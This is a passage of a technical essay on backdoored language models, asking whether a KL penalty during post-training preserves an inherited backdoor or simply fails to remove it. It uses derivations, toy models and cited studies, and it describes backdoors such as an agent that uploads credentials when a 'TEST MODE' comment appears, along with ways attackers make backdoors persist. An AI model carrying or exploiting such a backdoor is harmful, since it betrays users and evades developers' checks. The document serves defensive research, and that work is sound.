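# Whether a KL penalty preserves backdoors or merely fails to remove them

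## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless example, a model that wrote in English until a trigger appeared in its input and in German from then on. The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, which in this example is switching to German.

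Backdoors also matter to people who had no part in making them, because companies often build on models that others trained. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Cursor's coding model Composer 2, which starts from the weights of another developer's model, Kimi K2.5. If the starting weights contain a backdoor, the second company's training often does not remove it. There are two possible explanations. One is that the KL penalty, a common ingredient of such training, preserves the backdoor because it penalizes the model for departing from the model it started as. The other is that nothing in the training acts on the backdoor, so it would stay even without the penalty.

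### Training with a KL penalty

Developers adapt a finished model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they adjust the weights to make example responses to a set of prompts more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response in the group earns the same score, the reward contributes nothing to the update.

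A model that chases reward alone can drift a long way, for instance into nonsense that happens to score well. A standard safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and to subtract a cost for departing from it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write the resulting objective in essentially this form:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

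Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as $\pi_\theta$ puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

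When the starting model has a backdoor, the reference model has it too, which is why the KL penalty is suspected of preserving it. Suppose the reference model answers a triggered prompt in German 99% of the time, and training has brought the trained model down to 50%. Counting only the choice of language, the KL divergence at that prompt is about 1.6. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.08, while a correct answer might earn a reward of 1. The penalty therefore discourages unlearning the backdoor if the prompt is in $\mathcal{D}$. Because the average runs over training prompts only, the penalty has no direct effect on a prompt that training never samples.

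The penalty can sit in either of two places in the code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes both. The older practice subtracts β times the KL estimate from the reward before the update. GRPO leaves the reward alone and adds the same quantity to the loss, the number that training minimises. One might expect this to be a matter of taste, but Shah and colleagues show that it can decide whether there is a penalty at all. The simplest estimate of the KL divergence is the log-ratio on the sampled responses. Put it in the loss, and the expected gradient is

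$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

When the log-ratio is placed in the loss, its expected gradient is zero. The reference model contributes nothing because its weights are frozen, and the remaining term averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. On average, then, such a run should behave like one with β = 0, whatever the coefficient. In practice the term adds noise, and several of their runs became unstable. Placing the same log-ratio in the reward gives the correct gradient, while GRPO's usual estimator, placed in the loss, gives a biased but nonzero one. Anyone comparing runs with and without a KL penalty has to check the implementation first, since both runs may effectively have no penalty.

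### The claims as counterfactuals

Both explanations predict that a backdoor will survive training with a KL penalty, so survival alone doesn't show which is correct. They predict different results for a second run with the same backdoored model, prompts and reward, but with β set to zero.

*Active preservation* is the claim that the penalty helps the backdoor survive. It predicts a lower ASR in the run without the penalty. *Failure to remove* is the claim that nothing in the training acts against the backdoor, with or without the penalty. It predicts the same ASR in both runs. The truth could lie between them. If ASR ends at 90% with the penalty and 60% without it, the penalty accounts for 30 points, and something else must explain the remaining 60.

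A prediction of "no change" is hard to confirm. Zhan and colleagues measure ASR on 100 triggered prompts, which is a reasonable number for expensive agent tasks. At an ASR near 20%, the standard error is 4 points, and about 6 for the difference between two independent measurements, so a gap of 10 points could still be chance. Random variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication study on Llama models, describes backdoors that faded early in further training and then came back, so a comparison at one checkpoint can also mislead. If both runs end at 100%, ASR cannot show whether one of the backdoors has become weaker. The probability that the model assigns to the backdoor response would be a finer measure in that case.

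### Four candidate causes

The penalty is only one of the things that could keep a backdoor alive, and the others are often present in the same run.

A short run or a low learning rate (the size of each update) can leave the weights close to where they began and most of the model's behavior unchanged, including the backdoor. In the Llama replication, tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps needed to remove a backdoor by more than a factor of ten. Reinforcement learning also tends to change a model less, because it learns from responses that the model already gives. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that it stays closer to the starting model's outputs than SFT does, even without a KL penalty.

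Training may lack coverage, which is the share of training prompts that contain the trigger. Coverage is normally close to zero when the developer does not know the trigger. Without coverage, the model never produces the backdoor behaviour during training, so the reward function never scores it. The backdoor can then change only through spillover, the effect that updates on other prompts have on triggered ones because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. Spillover can be strong. The Llama replication removed, or at least suppressed, several backdoors by training the models to talk like pirates on ordinary prompts, probably because the new habit carried over to triggered prompts.

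The reward may not penalise the behaviour. If the model that switches to German is trained on mathematics with a reward that checks only the final number, a correct solution in German earns full marks. Even if half the training prompts contained the trigger, this reward would not favour English over German. Zhan and colleagues give a software agent a backdoor that uploads a file of credentials to an attacker, then train it with reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for resolving the software issue, partial credit for a patch that resembles the correct one, and 0 for no patch, with no deduction for the upload.

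The KL penalty itself could also preserve a backdoor, either directly, by penalizing changes in the model's behavior on triggered prompts that training samples, or indirectly, by keeping the whole model near its starting point. The small updates described above also keep the model near its starting point, and this overlap causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence.

The right fix depends on why the backdoor survives. If the KL penalty preserves it, lowering β helps but risks the drift that the penalty is meant to prevent. If the problem is coverage, lowering β does nothing, and the developer has to add triggered prompts to the training data or find other training that generalizes to them. Adding triggered prompts requires finding the trigger, which is an unknown string. Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that a vocabulary has about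 fifty thousand tokens and a trigger may be several tokens long, which rules out blind guessing. If the updates are too small, the developer needs longer or more aggressive training, which may damage other abilities. If the reward doesn't distinguish backdoored behavior from normal behavior, the developer needs a different reward.

Lambert's *Lecture 10*, on regularisation, lists recent training recipes that have no KL penalty towards a reference model, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty so that reinforcement learning would improve the model faster. Developers who dropped it may also have unintentionally made inherited backdoors easier to remove, but only if the penalty actively preserves backdoors rather than merely failing to remove them.

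### What "all else kept" can mean

Setting β to zero also makes the run learn faster and move further from the starting model, so comparing it with the penalized run requires choosing what to match. There are at least three options: the number of steps, the reward reached, and the distance moved from the starting model.

Matching the runs on training steps is the simplest option, and it is what most people mean by a controlled comparison, but it pairs a model that has learned less with one that has learned more. *Kevin* (2025), on training a model to write GPU code, includes such a pair, with β at 0.001 and at 0. Even at that small coefficient, the reward levelled off in the penalised run. The models may also end up at different distances from the starting model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that without a penalty, the KL divergence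 from the starting model grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. After a few hundred steps, the unpenalised model may therefore have moved much further, so it would not be surprising if its backdoor were weaker.

Matching on reward measures what the developer gives up for a given amount of learning, by taking a checkpoint from each run at which the reward is equal and comparing ASR. Work on ordinary forgetting, where the old behaviour is a useful skill and there is no backdoor, often reports both what the model learned and what it forgot. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran GRPO with β at 0.05 and at 0 and recorded the gain on the new task next to the loss on others. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) does something similar with three coefficients, and for the same reason, since a model that has learned nothing will not have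 forgotten anything either.

Matching on distance is the strictest of the three. A developer can log the KL divergence from the reference model even at β = 0, where it isn't penalised, and then compare the two runs at checkpoints where they have moved equally far. Suppose that after 1,000 steps the penalised run ends at a distance of 2 with an ASR of 90%, while the unpenalised run is at a distance of 10 with an ASR of 60%. When the runs are matched on steps, the penalty appears to preserve 30 points of ASR. But the unpenalised run was also at a distance of 2 at step 300. If its ASR was 90% at that step, stopping early would have preserved the backdoor as well as the penalty did. If it was 70%, the penalty protected the backdoor in some way beyond limiting the distance.

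Gao and colleagues give some reason to take the early-stopping possibility seriously. They varied the KL penalty while training against an imperfect reward model, then scored the results with a second model that stood in for the true goal. The true score depended only on the distance moved. They describe the penalty's effect on this score as akin to early stopping, but warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. At equal distance, the penalised runs earned more of the imperfect reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes this as a sign that they had learned a different policy, so equal distance does not make two models the same. The same result also means that a penalised model has moved less when it reaches a given training reward. A penalty that works purely by shortening the updates could therefore still show an effect when runs are matched on reward, and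 only matching them on distance would remove it.

The right match depends on the question. A developer who has a fixed number of training steps and wants to know whether to lower β can match on steps, and for that purpose a penalty that merely shortens the updates does preserve the backdoor. Testing whether the penalty protects the backdoor in any other way requires a match on distance, and the choice of distance matters. The size of the weight change is a poor choice, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that it predicts forgetting badly, while KL divergence measured on the new task predicts it well. Measuring the divergence on triggered prompts would be circular, because a model's distance from a backdoored reference on those prompts is nearly the same thing as the loss of the backdoor. That leaves the divergence on the training prompts, which is easy to log, but as Gao and colleagues note,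 a small, targeted change can still alter behaviour a great deal.

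## What the penalty does to prompts that are never sampled

Coverage is normally close to zero, so the usual case is a run that never samples a triggered prompt. Suppose that one triggered prompt, $x^*$, makes up a share $p$ of the training distribution. Write $R_x$ for the model's expected reward on prompt $x$, and $K_x$ for its KL divergence from the reference model on that prompt. The gradient of the training objective is

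$$\nabla J = p\,\big(\nabla R_{x^*}-\beta\,\nabla K_{x^*}\big)\;+\sum_{x\neq x^*}P(x)\,\big(\nabla R_x-\beta\,\nabla K_x\big).$$

The term $\nabla R_{x^*}$ could remove the backdoor if the backdoor behaviour receives a low reward, while $-\beta\nabla K_{x^*}$ would protect it. Both terms are weighted by $p$, so both disappear when $p$ is zero.

The KL penalty doesn't apply to prompts that are never sampled, because the objective averages the reward and the penalty together over the sampled prompts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a single average, and the code usually works the same way. In the update rule of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), each sampled response contributes its gradient times one number, a reward score minus β times a KL score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the penalty over the states that the trained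 model reaches, so if an agent reads files as it works, the penalty also doesn't apply to a trigger in a file it never opens.

Since $p$ multiplies both the reward and the penalty terms, a rarer trigger weakens both by the same factor. If $x^*$ shared no weights with other prompts, training would settle at the same balance between reward and penalty for any $p$ above zero, but with $p$ at one in a million it would need about a million times as many steps as training on that prompt alone.

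### How often a run meets the trigger

The reinforcement learning run that Zhan and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter agent made 150 updates on 32 tasks each, which is 4,800 prompt draws. If each draw independently has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, the chance of never meeting it is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{4800}\approx e^{-0.0048}\approx 99.5\%.$$

If one prompt in ten thousand contained the trigger, the run would still miss it 62% of the time. The run would be nearly certain to sample it only at a rate of around one in a thousand. The draws were not really independent, because the run went through a pool of 1,600 tasks about three times, and repeating a pool that lacks the trigger doesn't add another chance to sample it.

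Agents read more than their prompts, so they are somewhat more likely to encounter the trigger. Here the trigger is a code comment, which could appear in any file the agent opens. With four attempts per task and at most 15 turns per attempt, the run had at most 288,000 turns. If one turn in a million contained the trigger, the chance of it appearing at least once during the run would be up to 25%. The real rate is presumably far lower, because the attacker chose the string for being unusual.

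Sampling the trigger once would also achieve little. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles, then used GRPO without a KL penalty to see whether the models would learn an action they rarely tried. About half the runs learned the action when 35 groups were expected to contain a success that used it. That number is specific to their puzzles and training recipe, but if unlearning a backdoor took anything like 35 useful groups, a developer facing a one-in-a-million trigger would need to sample at least 35 million prompts.

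### If every prompt had its own weights

If a model worked like a lookup table, with a separate entry for each prompt, an update on one prompt would change only that prompt's entry. A triggered prompt that training never sampled would keep the entry the attacker gave it, whether β was 0, 0.05 or 10. Matched runs with and without the penalty would therefore have the same ASR. The backdoor would survive because training failed to remove it, not because the penalty preserved it.

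Real language models are not lookup tables, and a backdoor in a lookup table would be of little use to an attacker because it would work only on the exact prompts used to insert it. Zhan and colleagues tested their backdoor on 100 software tasks that were not used to insert it, and before any further training it succeeded on all of them. The triggered prompts must therefore share weights with each other. The KL penalty's effect on these prompts depends on how far they also share weights with ordinary prompts, because training can now change the model's responses to them only through those shared weights.

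### Spillover through shared weights

Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, minus the log-probability of the backdoor response on triggered prompts, so that a low loss means a strong backdoor. Let $G_{\text{bd}}$ be its gradient, and let $G_{\text{benign}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the developer's ordinary data. After one step of size η on the ordinary data, the first-order change in the backdoor loss, as Zhan and colleagues write it, is

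$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\approx-\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}G_{\text{benign}}.$$

Ordinary training strengthens the backdoor if the inner product of the two gradients is positive, erodes it if the product is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the gradients are orthogonal, as in the lookup table. Zhan and colleagues measured the negative case for backdoors that nobody had hardened.

In reinforcement learning the step goes up the gradient of the objective, so the same formula splits into two parts:

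$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\approx\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}\nabla R\;-\;\eta\beta\,G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}\nabla K,$$

where $R$ and $K$ are now averages over ordinary prompts only. The first part is spillover from the reward. The second is spillover from the penalty, and it is how β can affect a backdoor whose trigger never appears in training.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) shows that, to first order, the change in the model's output on any prompt is a sum over the sampled responses to the training prompts. Each response contributes its reward minus its penalty, multiplied by a matrix called a kernel, which measures how far a training step on one prompt moves the output on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which tries to stop models refusing harmless requests, uses the supervised form of this result to estimate how one prompt affects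 another.

Part of the kernel depends on how similar the model's internal features are for the two inputs. Tomihari measured this similarity for distinct samples and found an average cosine of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 0 would mean unrelated and 1 the same direction. These models are therefore far from lookup tables, where training on one prompt would leave the others unchanged. Tomihari also proves that when the similarities are not negative, this part of the kernel raises the sampled word more than any other word, whatever the prompt. In the model that switches to German, supervised training on English answers would raise English words on triggered prompts as well, which works against the backdoor.

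GRPO should have less of this effect because it scores each response relative to its group. If every response to an ordinary prompt is in English, the good ones raise the probability of English words about as much as the bad ones lower it. I therefore expect weaker spillover onto a language backdoor in reinforcement learning than in SFT, though this is an inference from the formula. It would not hold for a trait that good responses have and bad ones lack.

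Spillover in reinforcement learning can still be very large when the model learns something general. In the puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the model must switch to another. In one run, the model never tried the other tool for one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other rules to switch after a failure. This differs slightly from the case of a missing trigger because the prompts for that rule were in the training data, but the model was never rewarded for switching on them.

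### The penalty near the starting point

To see what the second part of the formula does, it helps to write the penalty in terms of the weights. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the difference between the trained model's weights and the reference model's. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Expand the log-probabilities around the reference weights. The first-order term averages to zero, for the same reason that the gradient of the log-ratio did when it sat in the loss. The second-order term remains, and averaged over the training prompts it gives

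$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\top}\big].$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The derivation uses the divergence from the reference model to the trained one, and the penalty in reinforcement learning uses the reverse, but *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) notes that both directions have the same local form.

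To first order, $\Delta\theta^{\top}F\Delta\theta$ is the average squared change in the log-probabilities of the reference model's responses to the training prompts. Other prompts do not affect it. If triggered prompts make up a share $p$ of the data, then $F=(1-p)F_{\text{ordinary}}+pF_{\text{triggered}}$, which restates the sampling-weight argument in matrix form. *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for changing single facts in a model, uses a similar matrix but computes it on a reference set of prompts whose answers should stay the same. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the training prompts serve as that reference set, whether or not they are suitable.

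The gradient of the penalty is $\beta F\Delta\theta$. It is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical, so β has no effect on the first update. It then grows in proportion to the distance moved, except in directions that leave the outputs on the training prompts unchanged, where it stays zero.

So the penalty does not protect weights that only triggered prompts use. The reward doesn't change these weights either, because its gradient also consists of changes in log-probability on the training prompts. They stay the same at any β, except for the effect of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step regardless of the data. A KL penalty on ordinary prompts would not stop these weights from shrinking, but the effect is usually small. With a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and a decay of 0.01, the values that Zhan and colleagues used to insert their backdoor,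 3,000 steps would shrink an unused weight by about 0.15%. Their reinforcement learning run had no weight decay.

An attacker can aim for this kind of separation. In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) confined a backdoor in a model that controls a robot arm to parts of the network that ordinary inputs barely use, making the backdoor and benign gradients nearly orthogonal. They report that the two gradients conflict strongly under standard insertion methods. How much a backdoor depends on shared weights therefore varies with how the attacker built it, and the effect of β should vary with that dependence.

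The penalty can incidentally protect a backdoor through weights that triggered and ordinary prompts share. If ordinary training moves such a weight in a direction that erodes the backdoor, the penalty resists the move because of its effect on ordinary prompts. The strength of this resistance varies greatly by direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) computes an approximate Fisher matrix for safe responses and finds that a few eigenvalues are large and most are close to zero. If the Fisher matrix of a developer's training prompts has the same shape, the penalty strongly resists movement in a few directions and only weakly resists it in nearly all the others.

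A student model that learns to match a teacher's outputs can acquire the teacher's other traits, even when the outputs are unrelated to those traits, provided that both models started from the same weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes the theory behind this effect, which is called subliminal learning. A KL penalty also trains a model to match a reference model's outputs on ordinary prompts, and here the reference model contains the backdoor. The penalty's step, $-\eta\beta F\Delta\theta$, never points away from the reference weights, because $\Delta\theta^{\top}F\Delta\theta$ cannot be negative, so it could restore part of a backdoor that training had begun to weaken.

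I would not rely heavily on this. A step that brings the weights closer to the reference overall can still move the weights behind the backdoor further from their reference values. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also tested three language models and found that traits passed to the student when training changed only small add-on matrices, but not when it changed all the weights.

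### A two-weight example

Both consequences appear in a model with two weights. The weight $a$ affects all prompts and starts at 0, while $b$ affects only triggered prompts and starts at 5. The log-odds of the backdoor response on a triggered prompt are $b+c\,a$, where $c$ measures how strongly the backdoor depends on $a$. Log-odds of $z$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the backdoor initially fires on 99.3% of triggered prompts.

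Ordinary training pushes $a$ towards −4, with loss $\tfrac12(a+4)^2$. The training prompts do not depend on $b$, so it stays at 5, and the Fisher matrix has a 1 for $a$ and zeros elsewhere. With the penalty, training minimises

$$\tfrac12(a+4)^2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}a^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a=-\frac{4}{1+\beta}.$$

The backdoor's log-odds end at $5+c\,a$:

| β | Final $a$ | Backdoor fires, $c=0$ | Backdoor fires, $c=1.5$ |
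|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 99.3% | 27% |
| 0.1 | −3.64 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 1 | −2 | 99.3% | 88% |
| 3 | −1 | 99.3% | 97% |

With $c=0$, the backdoor survives at every β, so a matched comparison would show that the penalty merely fails to remove it. With $c=1.5$, the same penalty on the same prompts raises the backdoor's survival from 27% to 88%, so it actively preserves the backdoor even though the trigger never appears in training. The values of β here do not carry over to real runs, because the effect depends on the penalty's strength relative to the curvature of the training loss. That curvature is set to 1 in this example and is unknown in a language model.

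When $c$ is negative, ordinary training strengthens the backdoor, and the penalty limits the increase. At $c=-1.5$, the backdoor's log-odds rise from 5 to 11 without the penalty but only to 8 at β = 1. Because the penalty resists change in either direction, a developer whose training happens to reinforce an inherited backdoor would make the backdoor even stronger by removing the penalty.

If the unpenalised run stops early, when $a$ has reached −2, the backdoor fires 88% of the time, exactly as in the penalised run at β = 1. The results must match because only one weight moves, so both runs follow the same line and the penalty only determines where on it the model ends up. The penalty therefore has the same effect as a shorter run, which fits Gao and colleagues' observation that the penalty's effect on their true score was akin to early stopping.

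Some theory exists for models with more weights, but only for linear regression. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) compares gradient descent stopped at time $t$ with a penalty of strength $1/t$ on the squared size of the weights, and proves that the error with early stopping is at most 1.69 times the error with the penalty. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that learns several tasks in turn, with a penalty for moving away from the previous solution. It proves that early stopping and the penalty can give identical results, but only if the learning rate and the penalty strength satisfy a matching condition separately in each direction. Using one learning rate and one penalty strength for all directions will generally not satisfy this condition.

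Adding a third weight can make the penalised and stopped runs differ. Let $s$ be another shared weight that also moves from 0 towards −4, but with a tenth of $a$'s curvature in both the training loss and $F$. At β = 1, the penalised optimum is −2 for both $a$ and $s$. An unpenalised run moves $a$ much faster than $s$, so when it is stopped at the same KL distance, $a$ is at −2.1 and $s$ only at −0.29. If the backdoor's log-odds are $5+1.5s$, it fires 88% of the time in the penalised run and 99% in the stopped run. If they are $5+1.5a$, it fires 88% and 86% of the time, respectively.

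Early stopping can preserve a backdoor better than the KL penalty if the backdoor relies on weights that ordinary training changes slowly, and slightly worse if it relies on weights that change quickly. An early-stopped run and a penalized run at the same distance from the reference model could differ in attack success rate (ASR) for this reason alone, so a difference would not prove that the penalty has a special effect on triggered prompts.

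### What the argument leaves out

The first-order formula describes one small step, but real runs take hundreds or thousands, and the formula can be badly wrong over longer distances. In the example, with $c=1.5$, the backdoor starts out so strong that its loss is almost flat. Extrapolating from the initial gradient to $a=-4$ predicts that the backdoor will still fire 95% of the time, but the correct figure is 27%. Strong backdoors may generally be less likely to survive training than their initial gradients suggest. Zhan and colleagues caution that their formula predicts neither the full course of training nor the effects of reinforcement learning.

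The quadratic form of the penalty has the same weakness. In a digit-recognition experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on an old task and used it to weight the changes in the model's parameters. If the quadratic form held over the whole run, the weighted change should have closely tracked forgetting on that task. It explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence on the new task explained 96%. The runs had evidently left the range where the approximation is good, at least in the form the researchers computed.

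Gradients also change as the weights move, so two gradients that start out orthogonal need not stay that way. Springer and colleagues analyse this for safety training, but their definitions would fit a backdoor equally well. To second order, the weights after training for a time $t$ have moved by

$$-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start. Even if $g$ has no component in the directions that matter for the old behaviour, the second term can have one. The displacement in those directions then grows as $t^2$. The damage grows as the square of that, $t^4$, so doubling the length of a short run would multiply it by 16. On this account a well-separated backdoor could survive a short run untouched and then fade quickly. The KL penalty would resist the drift only as far as those directions also matter to the training prompts.

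The theorem holds only if the second term points into the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call the degradation inevitable under their conditions, but computing this term for their language models would have taken too much computation, so they have not shown how often the conditions hold. Two other studies suggest more stable behaviour. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one prompt on others stays roughly constant while a language model is fine-tuned. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that a fixed kernel often described the training well when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word.

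The formulas above assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. A weight with a small but steady gradient then moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. A backdoor in weights that ordinary prompts barely use is therefore less protected, because Adam may move those weights at nearly full speed. A backdoor in weights that ordinary prompts do not use at all is still protected. Malladi and colleagues extended the kernel formula to Adam, so the approach still works, but an inner product of raw gradients is no longer the right quantity to measure. The subliminal learning experiments also suggest that the optimiser matters, since traits passed to the student with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even when both reached a similarly low training loss.

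Rounding, by contrast, can prevent spillover that would otherwise occur. Many runs store weights in bfloat16, a number format with few digits, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning updates can be too small to change a weight stored this way. With higher precision, the updates did change the weights, and performance on the task was the same.

Finally, ordinary text may contain something close to the trigger, but the argument treats the trigger as either present or absent. The trigger that Zhan and colleagues used is a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE" between vertical bars, and ordinary code often contains comments about tests. If one of these raises the probability of the backdoor response even to 1%, the training prompts do involve the weights behind the backdoor, and both the reward and the penalty act on those weights. Zhan and colleagues saw no false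 triggers on 100 clean prompts, so an average rate above about 3% is unlikely, but the rate could still be higher on the few prompts that most resemble the trigger. A run can therefore have some coverage of a backdoor without ever sampling its exact trigger, and the effect of β on those similar prompts depends on whether the reward discourages the backdoor response.

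## What the penalty does when triggered prompts are sampled

If the training prompts include triggered ones, perhaps because the developer has found the trigger and added it to the data, the reward and the KL penalty both act on the backdoor directly. The outcome depends on how large the reward's punishment for backdoor behavior is relative to β.

### The balance between reward and penalty

For a single prompt, the best distribution of responses has a closed form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by maximising the penalised reward under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

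$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $c$ is the same for every response to the prompt. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this optimum is unique and that the solution for one prompt does not depend on the others. The proof lets the model choose its distribution freely on each prompt, which a real model with shared weights cannot quite do.

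Suppose that every backdoor response to a triggered prompt earns the same reward, and every normal response earns $\Delta r$ more. Subtracting the formula for one kind of response from the formula for the other removes $c$:

$$\text{log-odds}^*=\text{log-odds}_{\mathrm{ref}}-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

For the model that switches to German on 99% of triggered prompts, the log-odds of switching are 4.595. Reducing the ASR to 1% would bring them to −4.595, a shift of 9.19, which requires a reward gap of 9.19β.

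| β | Gap needed to reach 1% | ASR with a gap of 0.1 | ASR with a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.009 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 93% | about 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.84 | 98% | 40% |
| 1 | 9.2 | 99% | 97% |

When triggered prompts are sampled, the KL penalty does resist removal of the backdoor, but at small coefficients a modest punishment overcomes it. At β = 0.001, the developer has to deduct less than a hundredth of the reward for a correct answer, and at β = 0.05, almost half. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the reward gap cannot exceed 1, so an ASR of 1% cannot be reached for any β above about 0.11. A stronger backdoor requires only a slightly larger gap because the formula is logarithmic. Starting from an ASR of 99.9%, the gap is 11.5β.

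The penalty matters most when the reward ignores the backdoor. With $\Delta r=0$, the optimal ASR is the reference model's 99% at every positive β. At β = 0, the objective is the same for all values of ASR, so the final value depends on spillover from other prompts. Adding triggered prompts to the data without also changing the reward can therefore backfire, because the penalty then acts directly on the backdoor while the reward does not. The penalty still moves the policy at a rate proportional to β, so its effect may be too small to see in a short run with β = 0.001.

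These figures assume that the algorithm doesn't rescale rewards. Standard GRPO does, dividing each score by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If only the punishment makes those rewards differ, its size cancels out. For example, if half the responses in a group show the backdoor, their scores end up 2 below the others' whether the developer deducted 0.01 or 1.

They also assume the usual direction of the KL divergence, which the literature calls reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for that case, in which the probability of response $y$ is

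$$\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda-r(x,y)},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For the same German backdoor, this formula gives a gap of about 99β to reach 1%, or 4.95 at β = 0.05. Yet it takes only about 2β to bring the ASR down to 50%, against 4.6β with reverse KL. Forward KL is lenient about weakening a behaviour and very strict about eliminating it, because it grows without limit as a response that the reference model often gives becomes impossible.

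A real model may not reach either optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that at small β, a model of limited flexibility tends to collapse onto a few rewarded responses. This would reduce the variety of responses but would not bring back a punished backdoor.

### When the model never tries anything else

The optimum is where training would settle, but reinforcement learning gets there only if the model sometimes produces a response without the backdoor. If the backdoor fires 99.9% of the time, the chance that a group of four samples contains a different response is

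$$1-0.999^4\approx0.4\%.$$

In the other 99.6% of groups, every response shows the backdoor and is punished equally, so the punishment disappears from the update, whatever β is. The run by Zhan and colleagues also made four attempts per task, with 4,800 prompt draws in total. If half of those draws had contained the trigger, only about ten groups would have provided any information about the backdoor, well short of the 35 or so at which half the puzzle runs of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues succeeded.

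At 99% the same calculation gives 3.9% of groups, or about 95 in that run. Going from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the reward gap but cuts the signal by a factor of ten. When measuring ASR, 100 triggered prompts are too few to distinguish the two rates reliably.

The gradient contains the same obstacle even when the number of samples is unlimited. Write $z$ for the log-odds of the backdoor and $q$ for its probability. The gradient of the penalised objective with respect to $z$ is

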